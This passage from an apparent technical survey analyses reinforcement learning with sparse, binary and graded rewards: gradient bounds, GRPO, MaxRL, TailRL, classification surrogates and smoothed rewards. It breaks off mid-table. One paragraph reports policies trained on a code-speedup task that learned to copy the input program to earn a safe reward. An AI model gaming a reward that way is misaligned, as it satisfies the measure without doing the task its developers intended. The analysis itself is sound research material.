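Suppose a smooth reward scores all of a model's likely outputs between 0.500 and 0.501. Its standard deviation is then at most 0.0005. A binary reward with p = 0.01 has a standard deviation of about 0.1, 200 times larger. The smooth reward therefore has a much lower bound on its gradient. These bounds are only upper limits, and a reward with a large spread can still have a small gradient if the spread has little to do with the parameters.

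The 2023 paper also tested how often this happens, using two small language models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, many inputs had almost no reward spread even though their average reward was low, and reinforcement learning barely improved the reward on those inputs. Rewards in this setting aren't sparse, so small spread can stall learning even when nonzero rewards are common. Raising the learning rate or the sampling temperature did not fix the problem, but supervised training did, because its gradient doesn't depend on differences in reward between the model's own outputs. On some datasets, supervised training on 1% of the inputs was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them.

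When the reward variance is small, the gradient starts small and cannot grow quickly during training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves this by showing that higher-order derivatives of the objective also vanish when the variance is small. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this lower bound tenfold. The theorem assumes exact gradients and very small steps, so it does not account for the samples needed to estimate the gradient in practice.

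The 2025 paper also distinguishes a reward's spread from its accuracy, which is how often it ranks two outputs correctly. Training can be arbitrarily slow even with a reward that ranks every pair correctly, if the scores of likely outputs are close together. The paper proves that training on a much less accurate reward can then raise the true reward faster. Spread depends on the policy, so a reward that separates one model's outputs well may give another model's outputs almost identical scores.

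These results apply differently to GRPO because it divides by the group's standard deviation. This corrects for a spread that is small only because of the reward's scale, but it also magnifies noise in the scores and doesn't help when every score in a group is the same.

### A combination lock

Long tasks can make success extremely rare even when each step is fairly easy. For example, suppose a lock has H two-position dials and opens only if all of them are right. A policy that sets each dial correctly with probability q, independently of the others, opens the lock with probability p = q^H. With 20 dials, random guessing opens the lock about once in a million attempts.

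The same arithmetic applies to an agent that must get 100 independent steps right. It succeeds 37% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, 0.6% at 95%, and 0.003% at 90%. Real agents can often notice and undo mistakes, so their success rates need not fall this fast.

If each dial has its own logit, the slope of p with respect to one logit is q(1 − q) times the probability that the other H − 1 dials are right. For random guessing on 20 dials, the slope is about 4.8 × 10⁻⁷. A correct choice on one dial affects the reward only if all the other dials are also right.

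*LongRLVR* (2026) proves a similar result for language models that must find several passages in a long document to answer a question. If the only reward is for the final answer, the gradient for selecting one essential passage is at most a constant times the probability that adding this passage would raise the reward. This probability is tiny if the answer also depends on several other passages that the model rarely selects. The bound also applies to GRPO.

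Suppose the reward for the 20-dial lock were the share of dials set correctly. The slope for each dial would be q(1 − q)/20 = 0.0125, about 26,000 times larger than with the binary reward. This reward also rises in steps, so it is no more continuous than the binary reward. It helps because each correct dial adds to the reward separately, which requires a verifier that can check each dial.

The lock is also hard for methods that don't use gradients. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) consider any algorithm that learns from a fixed set of recorded attempts. In the relevant theorem, an attempt earns 1 only if all H steps succeed, and the data show only this final result. The recorded attempts include each of the best policy's choices at least half as often as the best policy makes them. Even so, any such algorithm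 needs at least 2^(H−2) attempts in the worst case to come within 1/8 of the best success probability. That is about 262,000 attempts for 20 steps and 275 billion for 40.

With feedback on each dial, a single attempt would reveal the whole combination, because the learner could keep every dial marked correct and flip every dial marked incorrect.

### When end-of-task feedback is enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) show in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that feedback at the end of a task can be nearly as good as feedback on each step, even though it is far worse for the lock. They also study learning from recorded attempts, but in their setting the final score is the sum of the rewards for the individual steps. Their method looks for step rewards whose sums best fit the recorded totals, then passes these estimates to an ordinary algorithm designed for step feedback.

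Suppose the reward were 1/20 for each correct dial, with only the total visible. Attempts with the first dial right would average 0.05 more than attempts with it wrong, because the effects of the other dials average out. A few thousand random attempts would reveal this difference for every dial, even if no attempt opened the lock.

The guarantee depends on what the recorded data cover. Under random guessing, any particular setting of all 20 dials appears about once in a million attempts, but each position of each dial appears in half of them. Jia and colleagues prove that covering the individual positions is sufficient. More generally, the data must include each state-action pair often enough relative to how often the policies under consideration use it. The error then grows in proportion to the number of steps to the power 3/2 and shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the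 number of attempts. Seeing only totals therefore increases the number of attempts needed by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps.

Ren and Xie calculate more exactly how many extra attempts learning from totals requires. To come within ε of the best total reward, learning from totals takes a number of attempts proportional to H⁴/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, while learning from step feedback takes H³/ε². The two differ by a factor of H, so a task with 100 steps needs roughly 100 times as many attempts when learning from totals. Their proof uses a simple chain of steps with two actions each, where an action always leads to the same next state. The extra attempts are therefore due to compressing H rewards into one number, not to exploration.

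Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that collect their own data. They prove that a polynomial number of samples is enough when a task has low coverability, meaning that one fixed distribution of states and actions can represent reasonably well what any policy would encounter. On such tasks, learning from totals takes about H times as many samples as a comparable algorithm with feedback at each step. But they construct a two-step task where learning from totals takes exponentially many samples.

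In that task, the agent chooses an arrow from a large set of arrows in d dimensions, one of which is the hidden target. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the chosen arrow and the target, so that c = 1 for the target itself. The average rewards for the two steps are

first step: (1 + c + max(0, c − b))/3

second step: (1 − c)/3

total: 2/3 + max(0, c − b)/3

The set is spaced so that c is no greater than b for every arrow except the target. With step feedback, the second reward shows how close each choice was, and the agent can find the target in a number of attempts that grows only as d². In the total, the c from the first step cancels the −c from the second, so every wrong arrow averages 2/3, while the target averages 7/9 when b = 2/3. An agent that sees only the total can do little better than try the arrows one by one, and their number grows exponentially with d.

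Neither discontinuity nor rare success causes the difficulty in this example. The average total is a continuous function of c, with a flat stretch followed by a ramp. In the proof, the agent sees a binary outcome that is 1 at least two thirds of the time. The reward variance is large, but every wrong arrow has the same two-thirds chance of success, so the agent can't tell from the outcomes which arrow to try next. In Suk and Duan's formula, p(1 − p) is large but the gradient gap is close to zero.

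These results are compatible because their assumptions differ:

| Result | Final score | Main condition | Cost of seeing only the final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Sum of step rewards | Recorded data cover the relevant states and actions | Polynomial in the number of steps |
| Ren and Xie, sums | Sum of step rewards | Same kind of coverage | One factor of H |
| Ren and Xie, all steps must succeed | Product of step rewards | Same kind of coverage | Exponential in H |
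| Chen and colleagues, general guarantee | Sum of step rewards | Low coverability | About one factor of H |
| Chen and colleagues, hidden arrow | Sum of step rewards | Exponentially many first actions | Exponential in d |

The hidden arrow doesn't contradict the general guarantee, because its coverability is very poor. Each policy can choose a different arrow, and no single distribution covers exponentially many arrows well. With step feedback, the learner avoids this problem by using the simple formula for the rewards, which is hidden when it sees only their total.

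The all-or-nothing lock doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues' theorem either. We can rewrite its reward as a sum over steps by adding to the state a flag that records whether every dial so far is right, then giving a reward of 1 at the last step if the flag is still on. But then the data barely cover the later states where the flag is still on. With 20 dials, only one random attempt in 524,288 reaches the last dial with the flag on.

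The coding agent's pass-all-tests reward is a product over tests, so it resembles the lock more than the sum. Coverage is also a strict requirement for language models. If the state is all the text so far, as is usual, two rollouts that differ in one early token never share a state again, so covering the states is as hard as covering complete rollouts. The polynomial guarantees become useful only if many different histories are equivalent for the rest of the task, or if the final score has a structure that a learner can exploit.

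### What GRPO can do with a nonzero success rate

The results so far leave open whether GRPO makes reliable progress from a small p. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses an idealised version with a binary reward and a penalty for moving away from the original model. The strength of the penalty is β, and the penalty itself is the KL divergence from the original model. If p₀ is the original model's success probability on a task and pₙ is the probability after n rounds, then

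pₙ/(1 − pₙ) = p₀/(1 − p₀) × exp(1 / (β√(pₙ₋₁(1 − pₙ₋₁) + ε)))

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The exponential is always greater than 1, so every round leaves the odds of success higher than the original model's. Any value p settles at therefore exceeds p₀, as long as p₀ is strictly between 0 and 1. If p₀ is 0, p stays 0, because the update only reweights outputs that the original model could already produce.

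With β = 5 and p₀ = 0.01, p jumps to about 0.07, falls back to 0.02 and settles near 0.031. It did not converge in Mroueh's simulation with β = 5 and p₀ = 0.001.

The theorem assumes that GRPO uses the exact success rate, that the model can represent any policy, and that each round finds the best one. It also leaves out clipping, which limits how far one update can change the policy. These assumptions remove most of the difficulty of rare success. With β = 0.1 and p₀ = 0.01, the formula raises p almost to 1 in one round. At p = 0.001, using the exact p would give each success an advantage of 31.6, while an actual group of eight attempts can give at most 2.65 and usually contains no successes.

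In Mroueh's experiment, GRPO with β = 0.1 and groups of 16 raised the average success rate of a half-billion-parameter model from 21% to 37.5% on a test set of 1,319 school mathematics questions. Among the questions whose progress Mroueh plotted, those with an initial estimated success rate of zero barely improved. This fits the theory, but each estimate used only 50 samples, and a model with a true success rate of 5% would fail all 50 about 8% of the time. Some of those questions may therefore have had a small but nonzero p, which makes them a weak test of the claim about p = 0.

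The theorem also treats each task separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models tasks that share a set of solution strategies. Making one strategy more likely makes others less likely, because their probabilities must add up to 1. The paper proves that, under a condition on how well each strategy works across the tasks, every update that raises the average success rate lowers the success rate of at least one task. A task that depends on a strategy that has become less likely can then lose what little learning signal it had.

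## Theory of surrogate objectives: from classification losses to the log of the success rate

When successes are rare, the gradient of the success probability p is small. One response is to keep the binary reward but maximise some other increasing function of p. Learning algorithms for classification have long made a similar substitution, replacing an indicator function with one that is easier to minimise. Statisticians have proved theorems that show how such a surrogate helps and how it can fail.

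### The zero-one loss and its surrogates

A binary classifier gives each example x a score f(x), then predicts the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 if not. If the true label is y, the margin α = y f(x) is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. The zero-one loss is the indicator function of a mistake:

loss(α) = 1 if α ≤ 0, and 0 if α > 0

The average zero-one loss over the examples is the error rate. The classifier is deterministic, so the gradient of its error rate on the training set is zero almost everywhere, as with greedy decoding.

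The missing gradient can't be the whole difficulty, because this loss is also hard to minimize for algorithms that don't use gradients. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) proves a result about linear classifiers, which split the space of examples with a flat boundary. Even when a simple "all of these conditions hold" rule labels 99% of the examples correctly, finding a linear classifier that gets just 51% right is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP. That theorem covers only algorithms that must output a linear classifier. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) shows that matching the best linear classifier is also hard for algorithms that may output any kind of classifier, assuming that certain random logical formulas are hard to refute.

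Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, suggest that part of it comes from the loss not being convex. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line joining two of its points. Any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so an algorithm that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck somewhere worse. Two common convex surrogates are the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, and the logistic loss of logistic regression:

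hinge(α) = max(0, 1 − α)

logistic(α) = ln(1 + e^(−α))

Suppose an example has the label +1 and the classifier gives it a score of −2, so the margin is −2. The zero-one loss is 1 and its slope is 0. The hinge loss is 3 with a slope of −1, and the logistic loss is 2.13 with a slope of −0.88. Gradient descent on either surrogate would therefore raise the score, even while the prediction is still wrong.

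Both of these surrogates are convex, but the hinge loss isn't smooth, because it has a kink at α = 1. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^α), is smooth everywhere and stays closer to the zero-one loss, but it isn't convex, and at a margin of −10 its slope is only −0.000045. A convex loss that slopes downwards at zero is at least as steep at every negative margin, so even the worst mistakes produce a gradient.

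### Calibration and the cost of smoothness

A surrogate is useful only if minimising it also reduces the error rate. Let η be the probability that an example with features x has the label +1. The best prediction is +1 if η is above ½ and −1 if it is below. Bartlett and colleagues call a surrogate classification-calibrated if, for every η other than ½, the smallest achievable expected surrogate loss is strictly larger when the score is forced to have the wrong sign. A convex surrogate is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at α = 0 and slopes downwards there.

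For example, let η = 0.7. For a score f between −1 and 1, the expected hinge loss is 0.7(1 − f) + 0.3(1 + f) = 1 − 0.4f. The minimum is 0.6, at f = 1. If the score can't be positive, the lowest expected loss is 1, at f = 0. The wrong sign therefore raises the expected hinge loss by at least 0.4. It also raises the error rate by 0.4, from 0.3 to 0.7.

The excess error is how far a classifier's error rate exceeds the lowest possible one, and the excess surrogate loss is the corresponding gap for the surrogate. Bartlett and colleagues prove that

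ψ(excess error) ≤ excess surrogate loss

where ψ depends on the surrogate. For the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ. For the squared hinge loss, max(0, 1 − α)², it is θ². If training brings the excess surrogate loss down to 0.0001, the hinge loss guarantees an excess error of at most 0.0001, while the squared hinge loss guarantees only 0.01.

The contrast between the piecewise linear hinge loss and the smooth squared hinge loss extends to many other losses. Frongillo and Waggoner (2021), in *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Polyhedral Losses*, prove that every consistent surrogate that is convex and piecewise linear has a linear guarantee. For smooth surrogates that curve upwards enough near their minimum, the guarantee can be no better than a square root. According to Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*, the rate is exactly a square root for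 the common smooth losses, including the cross-entropy loss used to train most neural networks.

Smooth losses can make up for this by being easier to learn. With n training examples, the excess surrogate loss often falls like 1/n for a smooth loss but like 1/√n for a piecewise-linear one. For the smooth loss, converting to error takes a square root, which turns 1/n into 1/√n, so Frongillo and Waggoner expect the error itself to fall at about the same rate for both.

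This trade-off can be avoided. *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* (Cao, Bao and colleagues, 2025) constructs a convex, smooth surrogate with a linear guarantee for any target loss with finitely many predictions and labels. The construction builds the structure of the target loss into the surrogate and pairs it with a matching rule for turning scores into predictions. The logistic, exponential and squared losses keep their square-root rate.

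### When the surrogate picks a worse classifier

Calibration assumes that the model can represent any function. Without that assumption, a calibrated surrogate can choose a very bad classifier when a good one is available. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, show this with four groups of examples on a line. The following numbers fit their construction:

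| Position x | Label | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 | 1% |
| −0.01 | −1 | 49% |
| 0.01 | +1 | 49% |
| 1 | −1 | 1% |

Let the score be f(x) = wx. Any positive w misclassifies only the two outlying groups, for an error rate of 2%, and any negative w gives an error rate of 98%. At w = 0 the average hinge loss is 1. As w increases from 0, the outliers raise the average loss at a rate of 0.02 and the other examples lower it at a rate of 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098. The average loss therefore rises, so training moves w in the negative direction. The minimum is at w = −1, where the average hinge loss is 0.9898 and the classifier is wrong on 98% of the examples.

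Minimizing any calibrated convex surrogate leads to the same mistake on these data, because the surrogate's slope at w = 0 is the same difference, 0.0102, multiplied by a positive constant. Adding a bias term doesn't help, since the data are symmetric. A model that could score the four positions independently would label all of them correctly if trained with any of these surrogates.

Ben-David and colleagues also give a condition under which minimising the hinge loss keeps the error rate low. Suppose some linear classifier with a weight vector of length at most B has a margin below 1 on at most a fraction ν of examples. Minimising the hinge loss over all linear classifiers within that length limit then gives an error rate below (B + 1)ν, and no convex loss can improve this guarantee by more than about a factor of 2. With B = 9 and ν = 0.01, the error rate stays below 10%. In the example above,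 a margin of 1 on the inner groups requires w = 100, so the bound exceeds 1 and gives no useful limit on the error rate.

Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, concludes that consistency over all possible functions is not relevant to learning with a restricted class of functions. Zhong also cites experiments in which losses without this property performed significantly better than a loss with it. For an agent, the analogous question is whether one policy can do well on every training task.

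### From classification losses to success rates

Sampling from the policy already makes the success probability smooth, which gives reinforcement learning an advantage over classification. In the earlier two-token example, the right token has logit θ and the wrong one has logit 0, so θ acts as a margin. The failure probability, 1 − p = 1/(1 + e^θ), is the sigmoid loss. The negative logarithm of p, ln(1 + e^(−θ)), is the logistic loss.

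Both p and log p are smooth, but at θ = −10, p is almost flat while log p has a slope of 0.99995. Switching from p to log p therefore makes the objective easier to climb without removing any discontinuity.

Davis and Recht show that several common training algorithms already make a substitution of this kind. In their analysis, each algorithm maximises the average over tasks of h(p), where h is an increasing function. By the chain rule,

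∇h(p) = h′(p) ∇p

so the choice of h multiplies each task's gradient by a weight h′(p). The weight follows from how an algorithm uses its rewards:

- REINFORCE estimates ∇p itself, so h(p) = p and the weight is 1.
- Rejection sampling discards the failures and trains on the successes as if they were supervised examples. The average score among successes is E[R s]/p = ∇p/p, which is the gradient of log p, so the weight is 1/p.
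- GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)) in a large group, which is the derivative of 2 arcsin √p.

At p = 0.01 the weights are 1 for REINFORCE, 100 for rejection sampling and about 10 for GRPO.

In the two-token example, the effect on learning time is easy to calculate. With exact gradients and a learning rate of 1, as before, p takes this long to reach 0.5:

| Starting p | Maximising p | Maximising 2 arcsin √p | Maximising log p |
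|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 108 | 20 | 5.6 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 63 | 7.9 |

With only one task, a larger learning rate early in training would have the same effect as the weight. The choice of h matters more when tasks share a learning rate. Suppose two such tasks have success probabilities of 0.01 and 0.5. The easier task's gradient is about 25 times as large as the harder task's under REINFORCE, 5 times as large under GRPO, and half as large under log p.

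These weights also hold only for large groups. With eight rollouts per task and p = 0.01, Davis and Recht's formulas give an average weight of only 2.6 for GRPO and 7.7 for rejection sampling. As p approaches zero, the weights level off at √7 and 8. Maximizing the log of p requires a weight of 10,000 at p = 0.0001, but eight rollouts give only about 8.

### Designing an algorithm by choosing the objective

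Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, turn this analysis into a procedure. Developers often modify GRPO by rescaling its advantages, for example to emphasise harder tasks. For a large family of these modifications, the paper derives the function of p that the modified algorithm maximises, at least when groups are large and clipping is inactive. To go from an objective to an algorithm, a designer picks a function F, differentiates it, and multiplies each task's ordinary gradient estimate by F′ evaluated at the group's observed success rate.

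One popular modification multiplies GRPO's update by the observed failure rate, which gives the objective arcsin √p + √(p(1 − p)). The second term is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as success becomes certain, so it acts as a regulariser that discourages the policy from dropping all alternatives to its current solution. One can also directly maximise pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, whose gradient is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ ∇p.

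| Function maximised | Weight at p = 0.01 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 arcsin √p (GRPO) | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| arcsin √p + √(p(1 − p)) | 9.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| pass@8 | 7.5 | 0.06 | Nearly 0 |
| log p | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
| log(p/(1 − p)) | 101 | 4 | 101 |

GRPO gives extra weight to very easy tasks as well as very hard ones. The pass@8 objective gives almost no weight to a task once the model solves it half the time, because eight attempts then almost always include a success.

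### Maximum likelihood reinforcement learning

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, argue for log p as the objective because it is what supervised learning maximises. Their method, MaxRL, rests on the series

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Since (1 − p)ᵏ is 1 minus pass@k, differentiating each term gives

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

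Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term of the series. The later terms matter most when p is small, because the chance of at least one success then keeps growing with k. If the series stops after T terms, the weight on ∇p is (1 − (1 − p)^T)/p, which rises from 1 at T = 1 towards 1/p as T increases.

For N rollouts with K successes, REINFORCE adds up the scores of the successes and divides by N. MaxRL divides the same sum by K, and makes no update if K is 0. Davis and Recht analyse this average over successes as rejection sampling. Tajwar and colleagues prove that the MaxRL estimate is correct on average for the series cut off after N terms, so extra rollouts bring the objective closer to log p as well as reducing the noise.

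In practice, MaxRL also subtracts the group's average reward, so each advantage is (reward − mean)/mean. In the earlier group of eight rollouts with two successes, each success gets an advantage of +3 and each failure −1, compared with +1.73 and −0.58 under GRPO. If only one of the eight succeeds, its advantage is +7 under MaxRL and +2.65 under GRPO.

The experiment most relevant to discontinuity used image classification on ImageNet, where the exact gradient of log p is available because maximising log p is ordinary cross-entropy training. Tajwar and colleagues compared cross-entropy training with two methods trained only on a binary reward for sampling the right class. REINFORCE made no meaningful progress from a low initial success rate, even with many samples per image. MaxRL closely tracked cross-entropy training once it had enough rollouts. Both methods used the same discontinuous reward,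 so discontinuity can't explain why only MaxRL succeeded.

In a second experiment, a small transformer learned to navigate mazes, with a million different mazes for training. A brief period of supervised training beforehand ensured that the model sometimes succeeded. The experiment also tested RLOO, a version of REINFORCE that subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts in the group from each rollout's reward. MaxRL did better with 4 rollouts per maze than RLOO did with 128, and better with 16 than GRPO did with 128.

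MaxRL's advantage was smaller on language models and took longer to appear. When a 360-million-parameter model trained repeatedly on the same school mathematics problems, GRPO and RLOO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL overtook them at around 30 passes and peaked higher. Tajwar and colleagues also trained models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested each on four benchmarks. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on pass@1. In seven of the eight comparisons it also improved pass@k over both the original and GRPO-trained models, whereas GRPO often lowered pass@k at large k.

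### Is there a reason to prefer the logarithm?

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any transform h(p) to p itself. On a single task, the same policy maximizes every increasing function of p. With many tasks, a policy that can represent anything will solve them all and so be optimal for every h. They compare arguing over GRPO and REINFORCE to arguing over logistic and hinge loss, where the better choice varies from task to task. They allow that h may affect the course of training, and say that its practical effects across many tasks are hard to predict.

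The MaxRL experiments measure those effects, so they don't contradict the argument about the optimum. Tajwar and colleagues say the two papers address complementary questions. But the optimum can also change if the model can't fit everything, as in the four-group classification example.

Suppose nine tasks in ten require strategy A and the tenth requires strategy B, but the policy can't tell the tasks apart, so it uses A with the same probability q on every task and B otherwise. The average success rate is 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1. The policy then solves 90% of the tasks every time and never solves the rest. Maximising the average of log p, where p is the success rate on a given task, instead gives q = 0.9. The average success rate falls to 82%, but with ten attempts per task the average chance of at least one success rises from 90% to about 97%.

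Maximising GRPO's arcsine objective gives q = 1 in this example, the same answer as maximising p. The arcsine objective weights a task at p = 0.99 as heavily as one at p = 0.01, so it doesn't protect the minority. This matches the drop in pass@k that Tajwar and colleagues observed under GRPO and RLOO, although their real tasks may not have this structure. The example also shows that log p isn't better by every measure, because maximising p is the right objective here for an agent that gets one attempt.

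*RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) makes the choice adjustable by weighting each task by p^(−γ). γ = 0 gives the ordinary reinforcement learning objective, and γ = 1 gives log p. When p = 0.01, a task's weight is 10 at γ = 0.5, close to its weight in GRPO, and 1,000 at γ = 1.5. Like MaxRL, *RL2ML* has an unbiased estimator for a version of the objective adapted to the number of rollouts.

Zheng gives two reasons why a larger γ need not be better. The first is that changing the weights also changes the size of the update. If two objectives share a learning rate, the one with larger weights may perform better only because it takes larger steps, so a fair comparison would equalise the step length. The second is noise. With 32 rollouts and one success, MaxRL applies that rollout's score in full, while REINFORCE divides it by 32. A single success is a noisy guide to what successful rollouts have in common,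 yet MaxRL gives it as much influence as the average of 32 successes. The best γ therefore depends on the evaluation measure, on how easily each task's success rate can change, and on the noise. Zheng supports this with theory and stylised curves, which don't settle which value works best for a given model.

### Groups with no success

None of these transforms can supply the information that is missing when every rollout fails. The weight 1/p doesn't help, because the algorithm can apply it only to successes it has sampled.

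An algorithm could instead lower the probability of the failures it sampled. Scores average to zero over all rollouts, so the average score among failures is −∇p/(1 − p). Lowering the probability of failures therefore moves the policy by ∇p/(1 − p) on average, which is about as small as ∇p when success is very rare. Most of any one such update is noise, because there are countless ways to fail and avoiding a few of them gives almost no information about how to succeed.

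At p = 0.0001, about one in 625 groups of 16 rollouts contains a success. Davis and Recht conclude that no version of policy gradient can make progress on questions that neither the model nor the engineer can answer correctly.

### A graded reward as a family of indicators

A graded reward can still distinguish between rollouts when none of them fully succeeds. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* extends MaxRL to this case by treating a graded reward as a collection of binary ones. For a reward r between 0 and 1, each threshold τ defines an indicator function that is 1 if r exceeds τ and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is the average of the corresponding success probabilities:

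E[r] = ∫₀¹ P(r > τ) dτ

Suppose a coding agent's reward is the share of four hidden tests that its patch passes. The patch passes at least one test with probability 0.5, at least two with probability 0.2, at least three with probability 0.02, and all four with probability 0.0001. The expected reward is the average of these four probabilities, about 0.18. The indicator of each event is discontinuous, but the first three equal 1 often enough for the agent to learn from them. The graded reward helps because it includes events that are easier to achieve than passing all four tests.

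Maximising the expected reward gives each of these probabilities the same weight. The new method, TailRL, maximises the average of their logarithms, which weights each probability by its reciprocal. As with MaxRL, the number of rollouts limits the weights. With 16 rollouts, they are about 2, 5, 14 and 16 for the four thresholds. If the reward is binary, every threshold below 1 defines the same event, so TailRL is identical to MaxRL.

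To compute the update, TailRL splits one unit of credit at each threshold equally among the rollouts that exceed it. Suppose four rollouts earn rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Three of them exceed every threshold below 0.5, so each receives 0.5/3, or about 0.167. Only the best rollout exceeds the thresholds from 0.5 up to 1, so it receives another 0.5. Its total credit of about 0.667 is four times that of each middle rollout, although its reward is only twice as large. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average credit from each rollout's credit.

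In the maze experiment, models first received different amounts of supervised training, so that their initial rates of finding a shortest path ranged from about 1% down to 0.01%. All methods used the same graded reward, which gave partial credit for ending near the goal and more credit for shorter routes. At the lowest starting rates, TailRL learned the task with 16 rollouts per maze, while GRPO and RLOO failed to improve reliably. The differences were smaller at higher initial success rates. A method that directly maximises the expected best reward among k rollouts also improved from every starting point, but did less well than TailRL on single attempts.

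This result came from combining easier thresholds with greater weight on rare results. Partial credit alone wasn't sufficient, since GRPO and RLOO had it too. But it provided information long before the first complete success, so the result doesn't show that an agent can learn from a binary reward at a success rate of 0.01%.

In a test of object localisation, the reward was the overlap between a predicted box and the correct one. TailRL with 16 rollouts per image outperformed GRPO and RLOO with 1,024, even though this reward is graded and far from sparse. When vision-language models had to click on the right part of a screen, TailRL and RLOO had similar success rates on single attempts, but TailRL gained much more from repeated attempts. The 3-billion-parameter TailRL model needed 8 attempts per task to match the RLOO model with 1,024, and the 7-billion-parameter model needed 4.

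The last experiment gave the agent an easy way to earn a moderate reward. A 1.7-billion-parameter model had to rewrite C++ programs to run faster. An incorrect program earned 0, and a correct one earned its speed-up over the original, so copying the input earned 1. Before training, 74.4% of rollouts were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. The models trained with GRPO and RLOO soon learned to copy the input. More than 98% of their programs were correct, but even the best of 1,024 attempts was on average no faster than the original. The model trained with TailRL produced more incorrect programs, but its mean reward reached 2.92, and its best of 1,024 attempts averaged a 7.7-fold speed-up.

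The runs lasted only one pass through the data, and TailRL was still improving at the end. RLOO is designed to maximise the mean reward, but copying was not the best policy by that measure, because the same model could reach a policy with nearly three times the mean reward. RLOO settled on copying because it earned reward reliably from the start, while faster programs were too rare to outweigh it.

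## Theory of replacement rewards: when partial credit keeps the best policy and when it changes it

Maximising an increasing function of the success probability p instead of p itself leaves the best policy for a single task unchanged, but replacing the reward can change it. A new reward can rank two policies in the opposite order from their success probabilities, and training then favours the one that succeeds less often. Whether this happens depends on which failures earn credit and how much.

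### Smooth approximations to an indicator

The mildest replacement matches the binary reward everywhere except in a thin band around the edge of the success set. Levy and Ermon (2018), in *Deterministic Policy Optimization by Combining Pathwise and Score Function Estimators*, needed such a reward because their method differentiates through a learned model of the environment. They prove that for any closed and bounded success set K, and any open region around it, however tight, there is a smooth function that equals 1 on K and 0 outside the region. In practice, they use a simpler formula. If an attempt succeeds when some quantity h is at least 0, the replacement reward is

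1 / (1 + e^(−αh))

where α sets the steepness.

Levy and Ermon also state that as the smooth reward approaches the binary one, its best policy approaches the true optimum. Their proof covers deterministic environments with a single reward at the end. If success is possible from a given start, the best policy under the smooth reward ends in K or in the band around it, and the distance between its end point and K shrinks to zero as the band narrows. But an attempt that ends just outside K still fails. A smooth reward that reaches 1 only inside K avoids this problem, because any policy that maximises it succeeds whenever success is possible.

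With random outcomes, the potential loss depends on how often attempts land in the band. If every policy lands there with probability at most δ, the average smooth reward exceeds the success probability by at most δ. The policy that maximises the average smooth reward therefore has a success probability within δ of the best. For an action with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 and a band of width 0.1 on one side of a threshold, δ is at most 0.04.

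Levy and Ermon trained their method with smoothed rewards on three control tasks and measured its performance with the original rewards. In one task, Mountain Car, a car must rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill. They report that smoothing did not hurt performance. They also tried the smoothed rewards with A3C, a relative of REINFORCE that learns a value function to reduce noise, and got results comparable to those with the original rewards. One would expect this, because A3C never differentiates the reward.

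### The width trade-off

A steep approximation is nearly as flat as the indicator, while a gentle one has a usable slope but can change which policy is best. Suppose one policy never succeeds because it always ends just short of the threshold, at h = −0.5. Another succeeds on 30% of its attempts, reaching h = 1, and ends at h = −3 on the rest.

| Steepness α | Average reward, always just short | Average reward, succeeds 30% of the time | Slope at h = −3 |
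|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.378 | 0.253 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 0.182 | 0.286 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.300 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ |

The policy that succeeds starts to score higher than the other at a steepness α of about 2, where the slope at h = −3 has already fallen to 0.005. GRPO uses differences between scores rather than this slope, but at α = 10, the scores of failures at h = −3 and h = −2 differ by only 2 × 10⁻⁹, which is negligible compared with the constant of 10⁻⁶ typically added to GRPO's denominator.

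The formula also requires a number h that measures how close an attempt came to success. Levy and Ermon warn that a smooth approximation is hard to build when the state is an image, because the successful images form a very thin set in a high-dimensional space. Software patches pose a similar problem, so developers usually measure closeness by counting tests.

### Ten tests and two policies

Suppose policy A attempts an ambitious repair that passes all ten tests 30% of the time and none otherwise. Policy B makes a cautious edit that always passes six of the ten.

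| Policy | Success probability | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.3 |
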